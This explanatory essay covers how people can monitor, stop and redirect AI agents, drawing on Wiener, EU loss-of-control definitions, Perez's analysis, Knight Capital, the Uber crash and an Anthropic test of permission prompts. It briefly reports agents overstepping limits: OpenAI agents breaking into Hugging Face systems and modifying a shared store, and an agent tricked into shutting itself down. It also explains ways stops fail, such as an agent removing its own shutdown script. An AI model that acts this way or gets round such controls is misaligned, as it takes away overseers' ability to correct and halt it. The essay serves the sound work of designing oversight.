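# The human ability to stop or redirect AI systems, and why all parties would need to keep it

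## What does it mean for people to stay able to stop an AI system?

People can stop an AI system, in any useful sense, when they notice in time that it is going wrong and have a working way to halt it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), disputed what he saw as a common public belief that people can always step in and change what a machine is doing because people built it. He objected mostly that people may react too slowly, just as a driver who sees a wall may hit it before the car can stop. He warned against using a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because it acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to gather the facts first. He wrote that whoever starts such a machine had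 better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

Besides speed, Wiener worried that people would lack the information to know when to stop a machine. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory isn't fast and its off switch works the whole time, but the owner doesn't know he has a reason to use it.

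Neither the car nor the factory resists being switched off. Wiener did suggest that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, but he argued this by analogy with clever slaves in Rome, and his technical evidence was limited to checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. His points about time and information don't depend on that analogy, and they apply to any machine that works faster than the person in charge of it can follow.

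### Monitoring, stopping and redirecting

The problem is most acute today with AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their direct access to tools such as code, file systems and outside services. This access lets an agent carry out actions that a chatbot can only describe.

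Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its cloud accounts, which contain the rented servers, databases and storage the business runs on, and tells it to reduce the monthly bill. For a week the agent shuts down idle servers, as the company intended. Then it starts deleting the backup copies of the customer database, which cost money and haven't been opened for months. Although nothing has broken and the bill is still falling, this is a deviation, meaning behaviour of a running system that departs from what its operators intended or authorised.

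Monitoring means watching a running system closely enough to notice a deviation. Here that might mean logging every command and sounding an alarm when the agent deletes anything with "backup" in its name. The alarm alerts the engineer on duty, a warning Wiener's factory owner never had, but someone still has to act to save the data.

Stopping covers any action that halts the system or part of it. The engineer might pause the one task, withdraw the agent's keys or shut down every copy of the agent. The choice matters because withdrawing the agent's keys won't stop the deletions if it has already started a second copy with its own keys. A stop can also do damage. An agent that halts halfway through moving a live database may leave customers' records split between two places, so engineers look for a safe state, a condition in which neither the halt nor the halted system does further harm.

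Redirecting a system changes what it is doing without ending its operation. The engineer could instruct the agent to leave backups alone, or remove its permission to delete while letting it continue resizing servers. This keeps the savings, but the engineer has to know what went wrong, whereas a well-founded suspicion is enough to stop the agent. An instruction also helps only if the agent follows it, while removing the permission prevents deletion even if the agent would ignore an instruction.

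None of these measures can restore a permanently deleted backup. The time to harm is the interval between the start of a deviation and irreversible damage, and people must notice the deviation, decide what to do and halt the system within it. Its length depends partly on design. For example, the engineer has only seconds if the cloud provider erases files at once, but a month if it keeps deleted files for thirty days. Interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse what a system does, and that the system cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

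### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers say a person is in, on or out of the loop, meaning the repeating cycle in which an automated system observes, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the cloud agent proposes each deletion and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it deletes without asking while the engineer watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it works with nobody watching, within whatever limits the company set beforehand.

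Not everyone uses these terms so strictly. Perez notes that the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price count a person as "in" the loop if she is able to intervene in an individual decision. This would include many supervisors whom an engineer would describe as "on" the loop. Readers therefore can't tell from the claim that a product keeps "a human in the loop" whether the system waits for the human.

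A person placed closer to a system's decisions does not necessarily have more control over them. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out that some systems include a person only as a formality, with no real room for that person's judgment. Someone who supervises a system without approving each decision must understand the system and be able to intervene before a problem takes effect. They doubt that anyone can do this for AI-written changes to complex software, because even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will do.

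Full automation is sometimes sensible. A car's fuel injection runs too quickly for a human to check, but it is safe because its designers could list in advance the situations it would meet and the limits that apply in each. Manheim and Homewood draw here on classical control theory, which requires a known system and enough feedback from it. An agent with broad access and an open-ended task doesn't meet that requirement, because its designers cannot list the situations it will meet.

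### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, two terms that policy documents often use interchangeably. Control works at the operational level, before or while the system runs, through measures such as a software limit or a person who can block a command. Oversight is part of governance, takes place after the fact, or both. It includes incident reports, liability for damage and the right to have a person review an automated decision. They found a similar distinction in older writing on company boards, where control meant the capacity to start, limit or end an action and oversight meant watching what others do without doing it oneself.

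The distinction between oversight and control is not always clear. An inspector who rejects faulty products at the end of an automated factory line can be treated as a separate overseer of the machines or as a working part of a single system, and Manheim and Homewood accept that managers partly decide which description holds. They are firmer that any oversight meant to prevent harm needs control behind it. On their scheme, an alarm that detects odd behaviour is oversight, but it prevents nothing unless somebody can then act on the system. The company in the cloud example could have excellent logs, a monthly review and a risk committee and still have no way to halt a deletion.

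Perez separates stopping from oversight on different grounds. A stop is narrower than oversight because it is a last resort for when the ordinary safeguards have failed, but it is also broader because it doesn't have to involve a human. Certified flight-control systems already override pilots in some conditions, and an AI system could likewise halt itself first and call a person afterwards. The distinction is less clear in legal usage, because the EU's AI Act puts its requirement for a "stop" button in an article on human oversight.

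### Loss of control

When an AI system deviates from what people intended, the deviation is a fault if they can halt it, and something more serious if they try and fail or can no longer count on succeeding. European regulators have defined the more serious case in writing. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, gives providers of general-purpose AI models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

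Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four systemic risks that signatories must assess before they put one of the most advanced models on the market. One is loss of control, the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The appendix also lists possible sources of this risk. Some concern the model's aims, such as goals at odds with human intent, the pursuit of power, or resistance to having its goals changed. Others concern its ability to deceive people, reason about itself, copy or improve itself, or build other AI systems without human help.

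The definition is about an ability, so people can lose control of a model before it has hurt anyone. Because the ability must be "reliable", a shutdown that works four times in five would not satisfy the definition. The definition also refers only to a "model", while the cloud agent includes the software that runs the model and the keys the agent holds. The developer might be able to shut the model down even though the company using it has lost track of which keys the agent has. The chapter covers only models, although under its recitals providers should take the surrounding software into account.

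The appendices also list features that make a systemic risk worse, including that it can materialise faster than countermeasures and that its effects are hard or impossible to reverse. Wiener named the same two conditions, speed and irrevocability, 65 years earlier.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term "loss of control" appears in California's Senate Bill 53, a US Senate bill and the safety policies of several AI companies. Yet the House of Lords Library reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no agreement on which capabilities would lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to watch for.

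### Four questions about any stop

Talk of a "kill switch" suggests that the whole problem is to build a good switch. Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice as much as a device, and he breaks it into four questions:

- What can people technically halt, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects? (He calls these technical affordances.)
- Who has the authority to halt it, and over whose objection?
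- What evidence is enough to trigger a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts when people decide that the evidence is good enough, or dispute it afterwards?

He begins with an escalator because it is one of the easiest cases. Anyone may press the red button, which stops the machine at once. The danger is visible, and people need no expertise to recognise it.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes, most of them on the adjacent stairs. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. About twelve people had walked past before anyone called for help, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee stopped the escalator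 at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

On 31 July the same station had a similar accident. The machinery caught a woman's clothing, another rider hit the button, and she came away with a hand injury, as Elevator World reported in *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026). Two accidents are too few to show that the button made the difference, and the fall in July may have been less dangerous from the start. Perez also cites research in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine of ten public conflicts, so the February case looks unusual. But it at least shows that a stop can fail because no one uses it, even when the button works, anyone may press it, and the need is obvious. Perez adds that if anyone can press a button, someone may press it for no reason, and an abrupt halt can throw riders off their feet.

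These questions are harder to answer for the cloud agent. There are several things to halt, and the agent may be running in more than one place. The engineer, the company's management, the cloud provider and the model's developer each hold part of the power to stop it, but perhaps none of them is sure of being entitled to use it. A burst of deletions could be a malfunction or part of the agent's assigned work. If a customer is the first to notice missing records, someone has to decide whether an outside complaint is enough reason to halt the company's systems. Perez finds that such gaps are normal. No stop took place in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm he analysed, and only seven of the forty governance instruments he surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping.

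Two claims use these terms, and they need different evidence. The first is that anyone who runs a capable AI system needs a usable stop, one that works before harm is done and that the system cannot defeat. Whether this is true depends on how often systems deviate, how quickly the damage becomes permanent, and whether ordinary measures such as withdrawing a key are enough. The second is that every party must keep such a stop, including rival companies and rival states. One reason is that harm is not confined to whoever caused it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while under test. Another reason is that a developer who slows down for safety may lose ground to one who does not. On this view, each party should accept limits on condition that the others do too (reciprocal restraint), and each needs some way to check that the others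 comply (verification). A person can accept the first claim and still doubt the need for reciprocity, because a stop is useful to the party that has it even when others have none, though it gives little protection against other parties' systems.

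## What has to be built so that a running AI system can be stopped or redirected?

A usable stop requires seven steps. People, or software acting for them, must record what the system does, detect a deviation, decide how to respond, send the command, bring the system to a safe state, undo whatever damage they can, and restart the system without repeating the fault. A stop button only sends the command, so a company with an excellent button can still lose its data if an earlier step takes too long.

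### From the record to the command

The engineer on duty can learn only from a record that the agent cutting the company's cloud bill has begun to delete database backups. That record is of little use if the agent writes it or can erase it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, gives a general rule that monitoring must run independently of the agent and must not rely on the agent's own reports. The cloud provider's log would meet this requirement because it lists every command that reaches the storage service, whatever the agent reports.

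To detect a deviation, someone has to compare the record with what the company expected. A simple rule can catch a forbidden act, such as deleting a file marked as a backup, but it will miss an agent that reaches a violation through a series of reasonable steps. Perez cites Dhodapkar and Pishori's *SafetyDrift* (2026), an experiment in which a monitor caught 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every five seconds, that is about 18 seconds of warning, which is more than enough for software that can halt the agent by itself but gives a person little time to do more than open the alert.

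The decision is faster if the company sets a rule in advance, for example that more than ten backup deletions in a minute will pause the agent and call the engineer. Bengio and colleagues leave it to the company deploying the agent to set these thresholds according to its own tolerance for risk.

The command then has to reach the system and come from someone authorized to send it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If anyone can trigger a stop, attackers can use it against the company. He argues that the identity check should run independently of the agent, so that the agent doesn't judge which commands are valid.

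### The timing condition

The stop works only if it is faster than the damage:

time to detect + time to decide + time to execute < time to harm

Execution ends when the system has halted in a safe state, which may be well after someone presses the button. Suppose the cloud agent deletes 100 files a minute, the provider erases them immediately, and the only complete backup is the 2,000th file on the agent's list. The time to harm is 20 minutes. The alarm goes off after one minute, and the engineer takes another eight to read the log and decide. She withdraws the agent's keys, but sessions already opened with them stay valid for up to 15 more minutes. Stopping the agent can therefore take up to 24 minutes, which is long enough for it to delete the backup.

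A better alarm would save her at most one minute. If the company had limited each session to five minutes, the total would have been 14 minutes and the backup would have survived. The condition is useful mainly because it shows which step to shorten. It also shows when to leave people out of the decision. If the time to harm is ten seconds, even a well-trained engineer can't complete the first two steps in time.

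### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital traded by accident for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the details. No AI was involved, and nothing in the system resisted a halt.

The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician had installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. On the eighth, the setting meant to switch on the new code switched on an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and stopped the function once an order was filled, and it never tested the function again. So the server kept sending orders to the exchanges after the customers' orders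 had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Almost every step in the chain failed. From 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 e-mails about the fault. Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff noticed a huge position building up in one account. But their monitoring tool had no automatic alarms, didn't display the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they had come from.

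Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of other stocks. Stopping the orders left it with these positions, and the loss came from them.

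Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, if it could have absorbed a $50 million loss, it had five minutes to detect the fault, decide what to do and disconnect. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. The account had a limit of $2 million, so an automatic halt tied to that limit would have acted within about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but it hadn't connected one to the router.

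Besides a stop, Knight lacked a second technician's check of the installation, which the SEC thought could have prevented the episode. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule that requires such controls.

### Where to halt an agent

Knight had one router, and disconnecting it would have ended the orders. An AI agent usually depends on equipment and accounts that belong to several companies. Perez lists six sites at which someone can halt one, and finds that no halt at a single site stops everything. The main options, with credentials (the passwords and digital keys an agent uses) shown separately, are these:

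| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there ends | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The developer or host of the model | New output from the model | The agent's program, and instructions the model has already issued |
| Credentials | The company using the agent | Access to the accounts those keys open | Copies with other keys, and sessions already open |
| Tool permissions | The company using the agent | One kind of action, such as deleting files | The same task by another route or with another tool |
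| Server running the agent's program | The company or its cloud provider | That copy of the program | Copies and sub-agents elsewhere, and jobs queued on other systems |
| Processors and power supply | Data centre, utility or chip maker | Everything on that equipment | Everything on other equipment |

Perez points out that cutting the power, the option in the bottom row, may destroy the logs that people need to work out what happened, even though it looks like the surest option. He also notes that his list leaves out the channels agents use to coordinate. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they coordinated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that channel would have stopped the coordination without stopping any individual agent.

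The work that keeps running is often work the agent has handed to something else. The cloud agent may have told the provider to delete a set of files at midnight, and the provider's scheduler will delete them even if the agent no longer exists. The agent may also have started sub-agents to handle parts of the task. Anthropic's Managed Agents product, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, limits how many agents can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate to further agents. Such limits make stopping easier because they cap the number of agents the engineer has to find.

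For the cloud agent, a sensible order would be to withdraw its credentials, shut down its server, and then cancel its queued jobs. If the engineer shuts down the server first, a sub-agent running elsewhere can keep deleting files with the same credentials. Another system might need a different order, and someone should work it out before an emergency. Bengio and colleagues leave to future research how to retire agents in an orderly way, including their sub-agents and background tasks.

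### Copies and open weights

A copy of an AI system that nobody knows about is the hardest to stop. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. If a developer keeps the weights to itself and customers reach the model over the internet, the developer can end their access in one place. If it publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them has a separate copy that the developer can't take back.

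Bengio and colleagues describe the risks of releasing a model's weights openly as irreversible, and say users can remove the built-in safeguards fairly easily. They estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, its developer can withdraw it, but on these estimates a model with a similar ability could be available for download within a year. After that, people can stop only particular uses of the downloadable model, by closing accounts or shutting down servers.

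The useful decisions therefore come before the release. Developers can test what a model does after someone deliberately retrains it for harm, and can filter dangerous material out of its training data. Bengio and colleagues consider filtering the hardest safeguard to remove later.

### Why the stop must lie outside the agent's reasoning

If the engineer types "stop deleting files" to the agent, her message joins the instruction to cut costs in the text that the model processes. Whether the agent stops depends on the same process that has just gone wrong.

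Removing the permission to delete avoids this. Perez explains why by separating the model from the program that runs it. The model only produces a request to delete, and an ordinary program with access to the company's accounts carries it out. Without the permission, the request fails even if the model is trying to avoid being shut down, as long as the model can't restore the permission.

That last condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose the company keeps its emergency shutdown script on a small server in the same cloud account that the agent manages. The server has been idle for months and costs money every day, so an agent told to shut down idle servers may well remove it, even if the agent has no motive to resist being stopped. Singapore's media regulator IMDA therefore recommends that a kill switch run on a separate control plane, meaning a layer of infrastructure that the agent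 cannot alter.

### Throttle, pause, isolate, terminate, reverse

Bengio and colleagues make interruptibility the eighth of their ten principles for managing AI agents. They require controls outside the agent's reasoning and ask developers to provide a range of interventions, so that operators have options between doing nothing and shutting everything down.

Operators can throttle an agent to slow it down. They can also isolate it by cutting off its access to sensitive data or other systems, which is more severe than pausing it but less severe than terminating it. Operators should also be able to redirect an agent partway through a task, and whoever controls the agent's environment should be able to undo the effects of its actions. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework arranges similar measures as a "containment ladder", which starts by limiting how often the agent can use its tools and ends with a kill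 switch from which the agent cannot recover.

Mild interventions are useful because people can use them even when the evidence is weak. An engineer who isn't sure whether the backups matter may hesitate to shut down an agent that saves the company money, but slowing it for an hour costs the company almost nothing and gives her time to check. If a rule cuts the cloud agent from 100 deletions a minute to five after the first two minutes, the agent will take six hours instead of eighteen minutes to delete the 1,800 files left before the vital backup.

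In a case like Knight's, where each minute cost about $10 million, trying each milder response before termination would be a mistake. Bengio and colleagues say the response should be proportionate to the severity of the anomaly, so a severe one can justify immediate termination. They support this principle with policy documents and companies' descriptions of their own designs. These show that regulators and developers in several countries recommend much the same controls, but include no measurements of how often the controls work.

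### When an abrupt halt is dangerous

Engineers who work with heavy machinery have long distinguished between kinds of stop. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. Categories 1 and 2 both bring the machine to a controlled stop, but category 1 then removes power and category 2 leaves it on. An escalator's emergency button stops it at once, whereas the "glide stop" that Perez describes for ordinary use brings it gently to rest within 60 inches.

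Stopping a chemical plant the wrong way can cause an accident. The plant may contain material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Cutting all the power would stop the pumps that carry heat away, and the reaction could run out of control. So operators shut the plant down in a fixed order, for example by closing off the supply of chemicals while the cooling continues. Sensors and shutdown valves can carry out this sequence automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. Perez notes that designers commonly arrange this equipment so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state.

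Shutting down the cloud agent's server at once resembles a category 0 stop. That is the right choice if the agent is deleting backups, but if it is halfway through moving a live database, a category 1 stop would be better because it would let the agent finish or cancel the move before losing access. A pause that keeps the agent loaded and its keys valid resembles a category 2 stop. It preserves the agent's memory for inspection and makes a restart easy, but the agent may resume before anyone has found the fault.

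Designers can also copy the plant's response to a lost signal. The company could issue the agent keys that expire every five minutes unless a separate system renews them. If that system fails, the agent loses its access without anyone sending a command. But this means every fault in the renewal system also halts the agent, perhaps during a delicate task.

Whether a state is safe also depends on who relies on the system. Perez imagines an agent that manages a country's energy supply and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which need days to recover. He proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during such an interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing.

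### Undoing the damage and restarting

Some of an agent's effects are easy to reverse if developers prepare for it. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud recommends "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that operators can reverse each group as a unit. This works for changes to a database that keeps its earlier versions, but not for an e-mail that someone has read. Perez calls effects outside the agent's own environment the "blind spot" of stopping, because no halt at any site undoes them.

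Going back to an earlier version can cause new problems. When Knight's technicians removed the new code, they brought back a function that nobody had tested for years. An agent may also keep a memory of earlier sessions. If false information in that memory caused the deviation, restarting the agent with its memory intact may repeat it. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend memory checkpoints, which are saved versions that operators can restore. Tencent Cloud's Agent Runtime instead clears the memory when each session ends. This allows a cleaner restart, but investigators may need the memory, so the company should save a copy first.

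### Two ways to stop are not always twice as safe

Any one way of stopping an AI system can fail, so engineers provide a second. Suppose the company can stop the agent either by withdrawing its keys or by shutting down its server, and each method fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both methods fail 1 time in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100).

Now suppose a tenth of each method's failures have a cause that disables both. For instance, the engineer may need the same login system to reach either control, and that system may be down. The shared cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each method fails for other reasons with a probability of 0.009, so both do so together with a probability of 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total probability that both methods fail is about 0.00108, or roughly 1 in 900, which is almost eleven times the result of the simple calculation.

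Adding a third method that needs the same login barely lowers the combined failure rate, which stays at about 1 in 1,000. If the company instead separates the two existing methods further, so that only a hundredth of their failures have a shared cause, they fail together about 1 time in 5,000. The starting figure of 1 in 100 is an assumption, and a company would have to rehearse its stops to learn its own failure rate. Extra methods also cause more false alarms. If two automatic stops each halt the agent wrongly on one day in 100, together they will do so on about two days in 100.

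An attacker can make a system and its safeguards fail together. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state, and Perez reports that people discovered it only because it accidentally shut down the plant. He recommends that equipment under an agent's control also have a manual switch that anyone can use without a password. On a connected oven, for example, such a switch would share almost nothing with the software that might fail.

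### Is AI too widespread to switch off?

Some security specialists doubt that any of this could work on a large scale. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point argues that AI already runs on phones, laptops, networks and data centres. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," she says.

She is right about AI as a whole, and about any model whose weights are public. Nobody has a list of the copies, and their owners live under different laws and may not want to cooperate. The Conficker worm, a malicious program that began to spread in November 2008, shows what it takes to contain software like this. Perez recounts that antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names all volunteered to help. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't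 want to do".

The objection is much weaker for a closed model that its developer runs on known servers. Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models from every customer in June 2026, which would have been impossible if customers had held the weights. Such a withdrawal doesn't reach copies that the developer runs internally or that someone has stolen, and it may leave customers' programs running with work already queued. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that suddenly losing a model could also disrupt the businesses built around it.

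A single agent at a single company can be halted even if it is built on public weights. It needs a server, electricity and usually some accounts, and the people who control those can stop it without finding every other copy of the model. Many companies seem not to have prepared for this. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79 per cent lacked a tested way to shut down a running agent. The survey comes from Kiteworks, which sells data-security software and benefits when companies worry about this, but companies could close the gap it describes for their own agents.

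## Can human overseers notice a fault and act in time?

An alarm, a log and a way to withdraw the agent's keys help the engineer in the cloud example only if she pays attention, believes what she sees and is willing to act on it. People are worst at this when the system they are watching nearly always works. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

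### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge cites experiments from as early as 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can monitor instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but this didn't work well because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

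Taking over is even harder. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, and that requires more skill than usual. And she lacks a feel for what the system has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The engineer who spends eight minutes reading the agent's log is trying to do this during the emergency.

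When a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than people do, the person overseeing it can't verify its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A good automatic controller may even hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the controller no longer can. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

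### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes how the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Three aircrew died. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

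The Patriots operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained their crews to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to debate each target. But in 30 days the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 1,000 for a missile, there would have been about 41 false targets and nine real ones, and a crew that always trusted it would have been wrong about four times in five. The true error rate was far lower, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory still put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets.

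Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions in its article on human oversight, is the tendency to trust a machine over contrary evidence. It explains only part of what happened here, because the crews had little contrary evidence. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the batteries had poor links to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters. Loss of skill may have contributed too. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let officers' ability to keep track of aircraft deteriorate.

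The Pentagon keeps the full investigation secret, and the public summary doesn't show how long either crew had to overrule the software. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success because no ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. It still recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require new software, displays and training.

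### The Uber crash of 2018

The timings are much clearer for a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber was driving itself at night when it killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

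| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detected the pedestrian, about 350 feet ahead, but took her for a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and held back hard braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph |

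The operator was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

But the table also shows that the design left almost no time for a person who waited for the software to recognise the emergency. The operator needed almost a full second to go from looking up to steering. To prevent the crash, she would have had to spot the danger herself in the 4.4 seconds before the software recognised the emergency, while it was tracking the pedestrian without predicting a collision.

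Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms and the operator could take control. If braking within the limits they set could no longer prevent a crash, the software didn't brake hard to reduce the impact. The engineers had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the recordings that would have shown operators looking away.

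The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". Marc Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB still named her the probable cause and Uber only a contributor, even though 72 uneventful trips around the same route had made a loss of vigilance inevitable. "Inevitable" is too strong, because she decided to stream television, but a company that relies on a single bored person should expect her attention to lapse. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and let its own software brake to make a crash less severe, so that safety depended less on the operators' attention.

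### Alarms and blame

An overseer may also notice a warning and do nothing. If most alerts are harmless, people learn to dismiss them. Bainbridge adds that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators when something is wrong. At Knight Capital, nobody responded to 97 e-mails about the fault.

Fear of blame can delay even an engineer who takes the alert seriously. Suppose halting the cloud agent needlessly costs the company $2,000, while losing the backups would cost $1 million. The company should want a halt whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 0.2 per cent. But if a needless halt would harm the engineer's career half as much as a missed fault, her career is safer if she waits until the chance is above one in three. Even an honest, competent engineer can therefore wait far too long from the company's point of view.

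People sometimes err in the other direction. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching it to manual control.

### A test with planted commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these commands. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

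Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the time early in a session and about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic also tested a classifier, a separate AI model that checks what the agent is about to do, on the same commands. It blocked 937, or 89 per cent.

Adding the testers' check to the classifier's would have helped very little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two checks together would have stopped 89.6 per cent. The testers did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, refusing 5 per cent of them compared with about 15 per cent of those it caught.

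The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the agent and customers get more from it when it stops less often. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests wear people down. But he notes that the classifier let through 11 per cent of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

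Checking a computer's work can make a system perform worse, even when people check conscientiously. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with a computer's help than without it. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their work.

### Can oversight make a flawed system look safe?

If people are this poor at catching errors, a rule that requires a human overseer could do harm by reassuring everyone else. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms. An agency can adopt a bad system, point to the official who reviews its output, and let that official take the blame. Green wanted agencies to justify using an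 algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it.

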